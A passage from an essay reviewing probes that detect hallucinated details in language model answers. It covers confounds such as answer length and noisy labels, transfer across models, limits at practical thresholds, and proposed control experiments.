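In LongFact and HealthBench, the same long answer contains both right and wrong details, so the probe has to distinguish one name or date from another. Neither the question nor the length of the whole answer can explain the results.

The training data included trivia answers, so the probes had already learned from some ordinary right and wrong answers, but it contained no mathematics. The mathematical problems are therefore a harder test of whether the probes detect errors in general. The LoRA probe scored 0.88 on them, and semantic entropy scored 0.79. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the LoRA probe's lead was narrower (0.88 against 0.85), and semantic entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe.

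Solution length could explain part of the result on mathematics. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by the highest score of any token in it, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high one. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a solution of 200 tokens would have at least one false alarm 18% of the time, and a solution of 600 tokens 45% of the time. Hard problems probably lead to longer solutions and more mistakes. The main comparison doesn't include a detector based on length, so we can't tell how much length contributes.

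The labels are imperfect too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling program found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It labelled details as hallucinated when the search found too little information to decide. A probe could therefore learn to flag obscure names, and those flags would count as correct because the same program labelled the test data.

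A probe trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. Because the probe has only the finished text to work from, it must either use its own model's knowledge of the facts or detect the kind of detail that models tend to invent. Probes on larger models did better, which suggests that knowledge plays a part, though those probes also had more trainable parameters.

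*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) gives a reason to expect worse results on other kinds of error. It finds that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. Errors with no basis in the model's knowledge formed distinct clusters and were easy to detect, while errors caused by misleading associations looked largely like correct answers. Invented names should mostly belong to the easy group, so we can't infer from an AUROC of 0.90 on them how well a probe would catch a common misconception.

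A score of 0.90 is also not enough for practical use, as Obeso and colleagues acknowledge. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the best probe caught 72% of the hallucinated details on LongFact. When they used probes to make models withhold doubtful answers to SimpleQA questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

### Tests that would settle the matter

The most useful control would compare right and wrong answers to the same question. In the earlier example of ten answers to the Nobel question, eight were wrong and two were right, which makes 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Topic and difficulty are the same within each pair, so a detector that uses only the question scores 0.5. Semantic entropy also scores 0.5, because it assigns all ten answers the same value. It could still help decide which questions need checking, but it can't show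 which answer is correct.

Orgad and colleagues came close to this test when they used a probe to choose among 30 answers to each question, which raised accuracy. A probe that only recognised hard questions could not have done this. Repeating the comparison with answers of similar length would rule out length, the other main shortcut.

A second control is a classifier whose inputs are the text of the question and answer, and the answer's length. Researchers should measure how much adding a probe improves its predictions, as Li, Ma and Wang did for cybersecurity questions.

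Both controls need reliable labels. People should check a random sample of each grader's decisions, separately for answers marked right and answers marked wrong, because the formula for random mistakes depends on both error rates. They should also check whether the grader makes more mistakes on long answers or particular topics. If it does, a larger test set won't reduce the resulting bias.

Researchers can't compare right and wrong answers to the same question when the model gives the same wrong answer, such as "Haruki Murakami", every time. They could insert the correct answer, "Jon Fosse", themselves, but then they would be testing text that the model did not write. The alternative is to match the question with others on the same topic and of similar difficulty that the model reliably gets right. This is a weaker control, and researchers have to rely on it for the errors that existing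 detectors are most likely to miss.
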